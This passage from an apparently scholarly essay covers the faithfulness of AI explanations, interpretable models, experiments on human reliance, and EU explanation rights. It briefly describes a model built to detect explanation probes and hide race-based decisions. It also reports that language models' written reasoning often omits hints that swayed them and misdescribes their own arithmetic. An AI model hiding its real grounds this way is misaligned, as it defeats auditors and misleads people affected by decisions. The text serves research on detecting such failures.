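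That is a good solution for researchers, who know how to use a checklist. But a woman whose refusal letter gives debt as the main reason will not know that, with a different baseline, the main reason would have been her income. At almost no cost, the bank could be more honest by stating the comparison in the letter, with a sentence such as "You owe more than most successful applicants with your income."

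### How an explanation can be false

It is hard to tell whether an explanation is unfaithful, because people use explanation methods when they do not know what the model does. Researchers can test a method on a model whose behaviour they know. They insert a shortcut into the training data, such as a word that always goes with one answer, confirm that the model has learned to use it, and check whether the explanation ranks the word among the most important.

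Another test replaces a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which should greatly change any explanation of what the network has learned. Sarpong and Commey describe a well-known study by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, who applied this test to methods that produce a heat map of the important parts of a picture. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and deconvolution, failed because their maps depended too little on what the network had learned. Several other methods passed, though passing doesn't guarantee that a map is right.

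An accurate heat map can still mislead users about why a network gave its answer. Many heat maps show how much the output would respond to a tiny change in each input. Suppose the output is 1 − *e*^(−5*x*), where *x* is the strength of some feature. As *x* rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to about 0.993. But at *x* = 1 the slope is only 0.034, so a map that correctly shows the slope would make the feature look almost irrelevant.

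One way to test an explanation is to delete the supposedly important inputs and see whether the output changes. But a picture with pieces missing is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because of the damage itself. Retraining the network on the damaged pictures removes this problem, but it takes much more computation and tests a different network. Different tests also give conflicting results, and a method that does best on one often does worst on another.

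Dishonest institutions can exploit these weaknesses. LIME and some versions of SHAP run the model on artificial cases, some of which are very unlike real ones, such as a 20-year-old with thirty years of credit history. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues showed that a model can be built to tell the artificial cases from the real ones. Their model decided real defendants' cases by race and the artificial cases by an innocuous feature, so the explanations could point to the innocuous feature. Researchers have also manipulated heat maps, using changes to a picture that are almost too small to see. These changes can make the map show almost anything the researchers choose while leaving the prediction nearly the same. An auditor who suspected a model like Slack's could still catch it by comparing decisions about real people, as the auditors did in Zhou and Joachims's simulation, but an applicant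 who receives only her own explanation could not.

Despite these results, a method that is sometimes wrong can still be very helpful to people who can treat its explanations as clues and investigate further. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a program that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The program correctly classified 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting" and "Host". The developers could confirm this by looking at the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

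### Whether a post hoc explanation is insincere

Babic and Cohen think the problem is more fundamental than occasional errors. They imagine a law school that admits students by their college grades and admission test scores. On data for 150 invented applicants, a simple weighted sum makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. If the school uses the network, it can explain a decision by drawing a straight line that approximates the network's curved boundary between admission and rejection. This works well for average applicants, but a student with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that she needed a grade average of about 3.0, when the network requires 3.4.

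LIME would draw a new line for each student, which removes that error. Babic and Cohen reply that this makes matters worse, because two rejected students might each receive a line that would have admitted the other. They compare the school to someone who turns a man down for being under six feet tall, then soon starts dating a man of 5′8″. They conclude that such explanations are "insincere-by-design".

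The comparison isn't entirely fair. The dater stated a general rule and did not follow it, whereas LIME is only meant to describe the model near one case. Two such descriptions can differ without contradicting each other, just as two people on a hill can correctly report different slopes where they stand. But this defence holds only if the school tells students that the line applies just near their own case. Even then, a student who wants to get in next year may need to improve her results by more than the line covers, so it gives her little to plan around.

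In another of their analogies, a court clerk is asked why a judge denied someone parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and offers this as the reason. The clerk could just as easily have noticed that they all wore blue T-shirts. Babic and Cohen think that an explanation algorithm, like the clerk, can't distinguish a coincidence from the real cause. That is true of a simple model fitted only to past decisions. But LIME, unlike the clerk, can change the T-shirt and run the model again. If the shirt makes no difference to the model, LIME should give it a weight close to zero.

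Babic and Cohen make a stronger case for why the real reason matters. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a bank may justify refusing an applicant with any legitimate reason that fits the facts, whether or not it produced the decision. Babic and Cohen imagine two navy pilots flying one behind the other. If the first slows down because of thick cloud but says it was because the gap between them had grown, the second won't know to expect this in cloud next time and may crash into him. Similarly, an applicant who pays off her debts because the bank cited them may be refused again if the model had relied on something else.

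### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, concludes that institutions should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of using black boxes and explaining them afterwards. Her central argument is that a separate explanation cannot match a complex model in every case, because if it did, nobody would need the complex model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives one can't tell whether it is right in her case. Even an explanation that matched every output could misdescribe how the model works, since it could use age to predict results that the model had derived from criminal history.

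Rudin is equally critical of heat maps. A map may show which part of a photograph a network relied on without showing how it used that part. In one of her examples, the map that supposedly explains why a picture would be labeled a husky looks almost the same as the map for labeling it a flute.

With an interpretable model, the explanation is the calculation itself. Babic and Cohen add that this answers the complaint that requiring explanations holds machines to a higher standard than people. We cannot require judges to state what really moved them, because they may not know, but we can choose models whose calculations we can inspect.

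However, even the bank's formula, which is about as interpretable as a model can be, has no single main reason for refusing the woman. If the bank gives her the formula, she can work out the answer to any comparison she likes, including both rows of the table, which is considerably better than getting a letter that reports one row. But if the law or the bank's own policy requires a short list of reasons, somebody still has to choose the comparison. A simple form is also not enough to make a model interpretable, since, as Ribeiro and colleagues note, nobody can make sense of a weighted sum with hundreds or thousands of important terms, even if every weight is visible.

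### What readable models cost in accuracy

Rudin's proposal is harder to accept because interpretable models are not always as accurate as opaque ones. She reports, however, that for data in tables with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, there is often no significant difference once the data has been properly prepared. Her best-known example uses data on Florida defendants whom COMPAS had assessed. A program called CORELS found three rules that predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three, and they classify everyone else as low-risk. A defendant can check in seconds whether the rules fit him, and a critic can see that they use age and sex and object to it.

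Rudin also argues that when many different models do about equally well on a task, at least one of them is likely to be one that people can read. Interpretable models may seem worse only because nobody has looked hard enough for a good one.

On the other side, Babic and Cohen cite a mathematical argument by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and colleagues. Interpretable models are a subset of all possible models, so the best of them cannot be better than the best model overall and may be worse. The argument is valid, but the size of the loss can't be inferred from it and could be zero. Developers also never find the best possible model, because their data are limited, and a simple model may predict new cases better than a complex one that has learned accidental patterns in its training data. The three rules for defendants are only modest evidence for Rudin's side, though, because arrests are hard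 to predict from a few facts with any model.

The loss of accuracy is more likely to be serious for images and text. Unlike the columns in a bank's table, single pixels mean nothing on their own, and a rule written in terms of millions of them would be unreadable. Rudin and colleagues, including Chaofan Chen, tried to solve this in 2019 with a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of pictures it was trained on. It might identify a bird by matching its head to one stored example and its wing to another. On the photographs of birds they tested, it lost at most 3.5 percentage points of accuracy compared with similar networks without this feature, which is a small loss for many purposes. But Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2021 that the network's measure of similarity can differ from ours, so two patches may match for reasons no viewer would guess. The statement "this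 looks like that" is then true of the calculation but doesn't tell a person much.

A simple model that counts words may be good enough to sort messages, but no readable model comes close to large language models at answering open-ended questions or summarising a file. Test scores can exaggerate the loss of accuracy from using a simpler model, however, because some of the higher score may come from shortcuts that will fail later. For example, a model that ignored words like "Posting" might well have scored below the 94% achieved by the program that sorted religious posts, yet worked better on new posts.

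Babic and Cohen would make interpretable models the default, though not a requirement, and expect anyone who prefers an opaque model to produce evidence that it is more suitable. In organ allocation and criminal justice, they would accept some loss of accuracy in return for knowing the real grounds for a decision. This seems a better rule than a general ban on opaque models. A bank with a table of incomes and debts should have to try an interpretable model first, and will often find that it is just as accurate. A hospital that reads scans may have to choose between accuracy and interpretability.

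### When a language model explains itself

Language models can write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text can leave out factors that influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers, and selected the cases in which the hint had changed the model's choice. The written reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and that of DeepSeek R1 in 39%. If such a model assessed loans, it could write a sensible explanation about income and debts without mentioning that the applicant's birthplace had changed the decision.

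The experiments by Plunkett and colleagues and by Rastogi are more encouraging, since they suggest that language models can sometimes report what influenced their choices. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that written reasoning reveals more when a model cannot solve the problem without it, because the model then relies on the written steps to reach its answer. A model probably does not need written reasoning to decide on a refusal based on a few figures, so any reasoning it writes may reveal less about that decision.

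Researchers can now compare some of these accounts with what happens inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal features estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The tracing relies on a simplified replacement for the original model, which may not represent the original faithfully. The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they could check some of their conclusions by altering the internal features and watching the answer change.

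## What explanations do to people's decisions: the experiments

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the person who reads it, yet several arguments for requiring explanations assume that it will help. On this assumption, a doctor who knows why a system recommends a treatment should be better able to follow the recommendation when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this in dozens of experiments, many of them with doctors. The evidence that explanations help people follow correct recommendations is stronger than the evidence that they help people overrule wrong ones.

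### Two ways to improve a decision

The accuracy of the final decisions is, as before, *ar* + (1 − *a*)*w*, where *a* is the model's accuracy, and *r* and *w* are the person's chances of deciding correctly when the model is right and when it is wrong. An explanation can raise accuracy by raising *r* or *w*. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and doctors without explanations follow 90% of its correct outputs and catch 20% of its mistakes. Their decisions are correct in 83% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2). With explanations, they follow 95% of the correct outputs but catch only 5% of the mistakes. Accuracy rises to 86% (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05), although the doctors have almost stopped catching mistakes. Because correct outputs outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, a gain of one point in *r* offsets a loss of nine points in *w*.

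An explanation can therefore improve decisions just by being persuasive. The hospital could get the same improvement by telling its doctors to trust the model. Decisions would also get worse for patients whom the model serves badly. If the model is right about only 60% of people with some unusual condition, the same change in the doctors' behaviour lowers accuracy for those patients from 62% to 59%. To find out whether explanations help people oversee a model, researchers have to measure *r* and *w* separately.

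### Accepting good advice and resisting bad advice

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues asked 199 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. Each participant judged 16 reviews, first alone and then after seeing a model's verdict. About half saw only the verdict, while the others also saw which words LIME had picked out as important. When participants were wrong at first and the model was right, they switched in 29.6% of cases without explanations and 38.9% with them. When they were right at first and the model was wrong, they kept their answer in 71.9% of cases without explanations and 69.5% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

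The highlighted words thus made people more willing to accept good advice but no better at spotting bad advice. The effect on accuracy was small. With explanations, participants' accuracy rose from 53.9% before the advice to 56.3% after it, and without them it fell from 55.5% to 53.9%. The model classified 86% of reviews correctly in general, but Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that it was right about exactly half of them, and participants who always followed it would have done no better than chance. This weakens Buijsman's use of the experiment as a case of people ignoring a much more accurate system.

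*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern with explanations in ordinary language. The explanations increased the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice that people overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a change that could again be due to chance. If these rates held for a model that was right 90% of the time, people's accuracy would rise from about 67% to 71%, entirely because they followed the model's advice more often.

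Fluent explanations may even make mistakes harder to notice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether a person's income was above a certain level or whether a student would pass a course. Some saw only a prediction by the language model GPT-4o. Others also read its explanation, in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. None of the styles changed accuracy significantly. Participants followed the predictions more often when they also read a neutral explanation, and much of the increase seems to have come from predictions that were wrong. The researchers had not planned this last analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the rest.

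*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes another large experiment in which explanations made people rely more on a language model's answers, whether or not the answers were correct. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model cited sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Sources probably help because they let readers check a claim against something other than the model's own account. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) similarly found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely less on the AI system, while those who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. This is only a correlation, and people who already trust a system may prefer to read its explanations.

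### Better models and less attentive people

People may also stop checking a model because they know it is good. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to pick applicants with strong mathematical ability for a software job. The 44 applications came from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so Dell'Acqua could score every decision. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations without explanations from one of three systems, and knew roughly how accurate their system was.

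| Recruiters' assistance | Accuracy of the system alone | Estimated accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker system | about 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger system | about 85% | 74.4% |
| Perfect predictions | 100% | 84.8% |

Recruiters without assistance spent about 20 seconds on each application. Those with the weaker system spent about 10 seconds more, but those with the stronger system spent no longer than unassisted recruiters. Dell'Acqua concludes that an organisation may get better decisions from a worse system, because people stay alert when they use it.

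The evidence for that conclusion is weak. The one-percentage-point difference between the two imperfect systems could easily be due to chance. It was borderline significant only on a ten-point scale that also took account of the recruiters' confidence. Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), goes further and reports that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with none. The averages in the table suggest that they made better ones.

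The experiment does show that people's decisions can be much less accurate than the model they use. The stronger system alone would have judged 85% of the applications correctly, but the recruiters who used it judged only 74% correctly. Even the recruiters who knew that their system was almost never wrong overruled it often enough to lose 15 percentage points of accuracy. Telling people how reliable a model is may not help much either. In an experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues that Buijsman describes, participants agreed with a model 81% of the time after reading that it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time after reading that it was 60% accurate.

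The recruiters saw no explanations, so nobody knows whether explanations would have kept them alert. An explanation might have given an inattentive recruiter something to check, or another reason not to make the effort.

### Doctors and faulty advice

In an experiment published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians catch a plainly biased model. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the cause of patients' respiratory failure from case descriptions and X-rays. On their own, the clinicians were right about 73% of the time. A reasonably accurate model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map showed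 which parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

Jabbour and colleagues also used models that they had deliberately trained to be biased, including one that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The biased predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. Half of the clinicians received heat maps, but these did not help them regain the lost accuracy, even though the maps for this model highlighted bones, where low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs.

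This failure is striking because the maps were faithful and the fault was crude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, a general tendency to over-rely on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them, and cites evidence of it in medical diagnosis. But the form of the explanation may also have contributed. A coloured patch over a collarbone does not show a busy doctor that the model is guessing the patient's age. She might have reacted differently to the sentence "This model predicts pneumonia in almost everyone over 80", but the experiment used only heat maps.

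A prescription is harder to score than a diagnosis because often nobody knows the best dose. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) therefore measured how much advice changed doctors' prescriptions rather than whether the prescriptions were correct. They gave 86 intensive-care doctors 16 cases each and asked them to prescribe intravenous fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure. In each case the doctors saw either no advice, what colleagues had prescribed, an AI system's recommendation, or an AI recommendation with the features that most influenced it. The AI's recommendation shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 ml per hour without the explanation and 85 with it, so the explanation added no influence.

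The doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Their individual ratings were unrelated to how closely they followed the explained advice, so a hospital can't find out whether explanations work by asking doctors if they like them. Several doctors commented that the features the system cited did not seem physiologically plausible. Nagendran and colleagues argue that these systems are valuable partly because they find patterns doctors can't see, but that an explanation citing such a pattern is unlikely to convince a doctor. Selbst and Barocas would call a recommendation based on such a pattern nonintuitive. A list of important features does not give the doctor a reason to believe in the pattern.

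### Trials and reviews from 2025 and 2026

Some newer experiments have produced results more favorable to explanations. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) reports that 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explained advice, on an accuracy measure that weights both kinds of error equally. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. But in a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans, AI predictions raised accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding heat maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review that reports this study, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), rated only eight of the studies it covered, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias.

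The most useful summary for medicine is *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Of the 45 studies it reviewed, 13 tested how explanations affected clinicians' performance. Five of these reported an improvement, six no effect and two a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept the system's wrong recommendations. These counts ignore the studies' size and quality, and only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2025) pooled the results of experiments on classification tasks. People did better with explained AI advice, but the explanations were not the main cause of the improvement, and their apparent effect varied with the study's risk of bias.

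The newer work therefore suggests that explanations sometimes help, but it does not show that they reliably help people catch errors. The studies disagree partly because their designs differ. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a gain, but the researchers used only cases in which the advice was correct. Their experiment could measure *r* but not *w*, so an explanation that made people believe any advice, right or wrong, would also have produced a gain.

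Results also depend on whether an explanation contains anything the person doesn't already know. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. Explanations made people better at detecting deceptive writing, which most people do poorly. They did little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, because readers could work out almost all of the same information themselves. An explanation can sometimes help a person reach a correct decision even when the AI's prediction is wrong. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* (2025) describes laypeople reading radiology reports who began with a wrong answer, saw the explanation for a wrong AI prediction, and switched to the right answer, apparently because the explanation prompted them to think again.

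According to *AI Consilium* (2026), a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues found that doctors diagnosed patients better with a language-model system than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the system did alone. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained substantial errors. Being able to question the system at length gives a doctor more chances to find a mistake, but also to be talked out of a correct view.

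A hospital that only wants more accurate decisions has options other than explained advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared explained advice with a procedure in which a person and an AI system judge each case independently and a tiebreaker settles disagreements. The independent procedure was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. In one data set, explanations had helped expert dermatologists no more than plain advice, but the independent procedure raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The procedure resembles the Swedish breast-screening arrangement, and it works partly because nobody sees the AI system's answer before forming their own.

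A system can also show how confident it is. In an experiment with 110 people, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) held the AI's accuracy at 66% and varied how well its stated confidence distinguished its correct answers from its mistakes. People made better decisions when the confidence was more informative, and they could tell when to doubt an answer without knowing how the system had reached it.

### Explanations that people would rather not see

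In all of these experiments, researchers showed people the explanation. In 2025, Alex Chan, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied whether people look at explanations when they have a choice. In his experiment, described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should get a real, interest-free loan of $10,000. An AI system had rated one borrower low-risk and the other high-risk. About 80% of participants chose to see these ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation when they could.

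Participants who earned a larger bonus if borrowers repaid were more likely than others to look at the ratings but also more likely to avoid the explanations, especially when they knew the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness audits, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment. When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, the gap almost vanished. Participants were evidently avoiding the knowledge that the profitable choice might be discriminatory, rather than the effort of reading.

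They had reason to expect the information to make a difference. According to the abstract of Chan's paper, reprinted in the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026), participants were more likely to override the AI when an explanation showed that it had penalised borrowers who were women or not white. The formula for accuracy cannot measure this benefit, because it counts an override as a mistake whenever the model was right about repayment, even if the person believed the prediction but thought it wrong to act on it.

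In Chan's second experiment, which did not involve fairness, an AI system labelled a loan high-risk, possibly because the borrower had not worked for two years. Participants stated how much they would pay to learn whether that gap was the reason. Chan then told them that the borrower had spent the two years earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants would now know to discount the label if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose (by 23.7%) only when Chan led them through this reasoning.

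These results give reason not to leave explanation to the market. Lenders will pay for explanations if they expect to profit from them, but the people who make the decisions may prefer not to know what an explanation would reveal, and may not realise how it could correct their decisions. Applicants have the most to gain from explanations but do not buy the software, so weak demand from lenders is poor evidence that explanations are worthless.

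The participants were not professional loan officers, and a bank may not behave like an individual working for a bonus. Its lawyers might insist on explanations to avoid a discrimination suit, or might prefer to have no record of the reasons. But the experiment suggests that an "explain" button for staff is not enough if the explanations are meant to expose discrimination. They should also go to someone who gains nothing by ignoring them, such as an auditor or the applicant.

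### Which arguments depend on these results

The experiments matter most to those who defend explanations as a means to better decisions or to human oversight. If a hospital says its opaque model is safe because doctors see an explanation and can overrule it, the hospital needs evidence that its own doctors catch more mistakes with explanations, which it cannot assume from the literature. Muralidharan and Savulescu need similar evidence for Justifiable AI, which relies on a person to read generated arguments and reject bad ones. Marusich's participants read generated arguments and apparently became less discerning. They were laypeople making quick guesses about strangers, so experts with more time might do better, but this needs to be tested.

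The evidence against explanations has limits too. Most of these experiments used highlighted words, heat maps or short texts to explain an opaque model, so they provide little evidence about the readable models Rudin recommends. They also tested people deciding one case after another, not developers looking for a fault. A developer who learns from LIME that a program relies on the word "Posting" can spend a week investigating and needs to find the problem only once.

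The participants in these experiments were using a model's advice, whereas Vredenburgh's argument is about the people affected by the decision. A loan applicant may learn from an explanation that the bank has the wrong date of birth, even if the explanation doesn't make a loan officer's decisions more accurate. Vredenburgh's argument does rest on the empirical assumption that people can use the explanations they receive to plan and to complain, but testing it would require experiments with applicants.

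An institution may also owe people an explanation that does not improve its decisions. We would not let a judge keep her reasons secret if research showed that stating them made her verdicts no more accurate. If patients deserve reasons out of respect, or citizens need them to tell whether officials are using their power properly, a finding about diagnostic accuracy does not weaken the claim. Such findings do, however, limit what an agency can offer in place of an explanation. It cannot reassure the public by saying that a person approves every output if that person seldom notices errors.

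## What the law requires

Legislators and courts have given some people a right to learn why an automated system turned them down. The rules vary in who may ask, what the answer must contain and what the person can do with it. If a bank's system turns down a woman in Vienna, she can ask how it used her data to reach that decision. In Chicago, she would get a short list of the main reasons.

### What European data protection law promises

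The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the automatic refusal of an online loan application. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, if the person explicitly consents or if legislation authorises it. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, state her view and contest the decision.

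When organisations obtain someone's data, Articles 13 and 14 require them to tell that person about this kind of decision-making, and Article 15 lets the person ask about it later. In each case, the organisation must provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" and describe the significance and likely consequences of the decision-making for that person. A right to an explanation of the decision itself appears only in Recital 71. Recitals set out the reasons for a law and help courts to interpret it, but they are not binding on their own.

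Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi therefore argued in 2017, in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, that people had only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a particular decision. Articles 13 and 14 can only require the general kind, because they apply when an organisation collects someone's data, before it has decided anything. Article 15 repeats their wording, and Wachter and her colleagues read it the same way. They also pointed out that lawmakers had considered putting a right to explanation into the binding text but left it in the recital.

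Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied the same year in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*. They argued that the information must be meaningful to the person who receives it and should at least enable her to exercise her other rights under the Regulation. They also doubted that general and particular explanations are so different. If a system always returns the same output for the same input, someone who fully understands the system and knows her own data can work out why it refused her.

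That is clearly true of a bank that adds and subtracts a few figures. It is less helpful for a large neural network, because no general description short enough to read would let anyone reconstruct a particular output. But Selbst and Powles's argument about purpose is stronger. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who finds in Article 22 "a version of algorithmic due process", meaning an opportunity to be heard. That opportunity is of little use to someone who does not know what she has to answer. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025) similarly treats the right to challenge a decision as a sign that the GDPR contains an implicit right to explanation.

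### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

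The agency had given CK only a score and a statement that certain socio-demographic data had "equal weighting". The score suggested that her credit was very good, so it didn't explain why the operator had turned her down. In October 2019 an Austrian court found that the agency had broken the GDPR, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough. CK went to court over this, and the Administrative Court of Vienna asked the Court of Justice what she was entitled to.

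The Court held on 27 February 2025 that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated procedure worked and of its result. It reasoned mainly that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, briefly and in plain language, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It must do this even if its calculations are complicated.

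The agency also cannot just hand over the algorithm. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had recommended giving CK the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Court of Justice ruled that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It suggested that the agency could instead tell CK to what extent different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, so it would not tell her whether the agency had good grounds for using her address, for example.

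CK would also have to believe the explanation. She complained partly that the agency's account did not fit what had happened, so the expert had proposed giving her a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. Such a list could contain other people's data, and the formula might be a trade secret. The Court held that a company that objects on these grounds must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled this out because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

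This division of labour is sensible because CK needs a short explanation, and an official who can see the formula is better able to check whether that explanation is true. It also means that someone other than the company decides what stays secret. But the arrangement depends on authorities with enough technical staff, and on people as persistent as CK, who waited more than five years between the first court ruling and the answer from Luxembourg. Within two weeks of the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about what the judgment meant for credit scoring.

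The purpose the Court gave is close to Vredenburgh's, especially to what she calls accountability. But the right is narrower than hers because it covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held in 2023 that an agency itself makes such a decision when it calculates a score, if the lender draws strongly on that score. An agency is therefore not exempt just because the phone company made the final choice. But if a bank employee actually weighs the score against other information, the applicant may have no claim under these provisions. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* reports that many scholars doubt the right's effectiveness for reasons like this.

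A newer law, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, fills part of the gap for borrowers. Under its rules, which were due to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can ask for an explanation and a human review whenever a lender's assessment of her involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) regards the GDPR as an important guide to what lenders must explain, because the two laws use similar language. The European Commission has proposed amending the GDPR, but lawmakers were still negotiating those changes in the summer of 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

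### Decisions that people make with AI systems

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places duties on those who develop or use "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists some of these, in areas such as employment, education, credit, policing, migration and the courts. Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for the organisations that use it, called deployers, to interpret its output. Developers must also supply instructions that state the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

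Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 gives anything to the person the decision affects. Article 13 partly reflects the view that tested reliability is a basis for trust, since deployers have to know how well the system performs. Article 14 rests on the hope that an informed person will catch the system's mistakes. The experiments with clinicians and recruiters give limited support to that hope, and reminding people of automation bias is unlikely to be enough to protect them from it.

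Under the European Commission's current text of *Article 86*, a person affected by a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of a high-risk system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. She has this right if a deployer based the decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even when a bank employee relies on a score but makes the decision himself. It covers the systems in Annex III except, as Steptoe notes, safety components of critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas or electricity. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right.

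Article 86 does not clearly require an explanation of the model. A bank might comply by writing that an automated risk score counted heavily in its assessment, and that it refused the loan because the applicant's debts were high for her income. This gives defenders of justifiability part of what they want, because it explains the decision rather than the software. But the bank only has to state the main elements of its decision, not show that they were good reasons for it.

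According to the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, Article 86 entered the Act with relatively little attention, while lawmakers were arguing about prohibited uses and generative AI. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which had campaigned for the right, warns in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it could become "a purely formal obligation" unless official guidelines spell out its content. BEUC wants deployers to provide explanations without being asked, to justify any refusal within a fixed time, and to give people enough information to recognise a breach of the Act and complain to the authorities. It argues that the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment should guide the interpretation of Article 86.

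The argument from purpose is persuasive, because a right to complain is little use to people who cannot tell whether they have grounds. The argument from wording is weaker, because Article 86 refers to the system's role and the elements of the decision, whereas the GDPR refers to the logic involved. BEUC also hopes that explanations could reveal biased data or a failure to validate the system, but few banks will admit such faults in a letter to a customer. Inspectors are more likely to find them. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documentation about high-risk systems. This is the closest the Act comes here to the public's claim that Lazar and Pamuk defend. But when the Future of Privacy Forum published *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* in the summer of 2026, several member states had not yet appointed some of the supervisory authorities.

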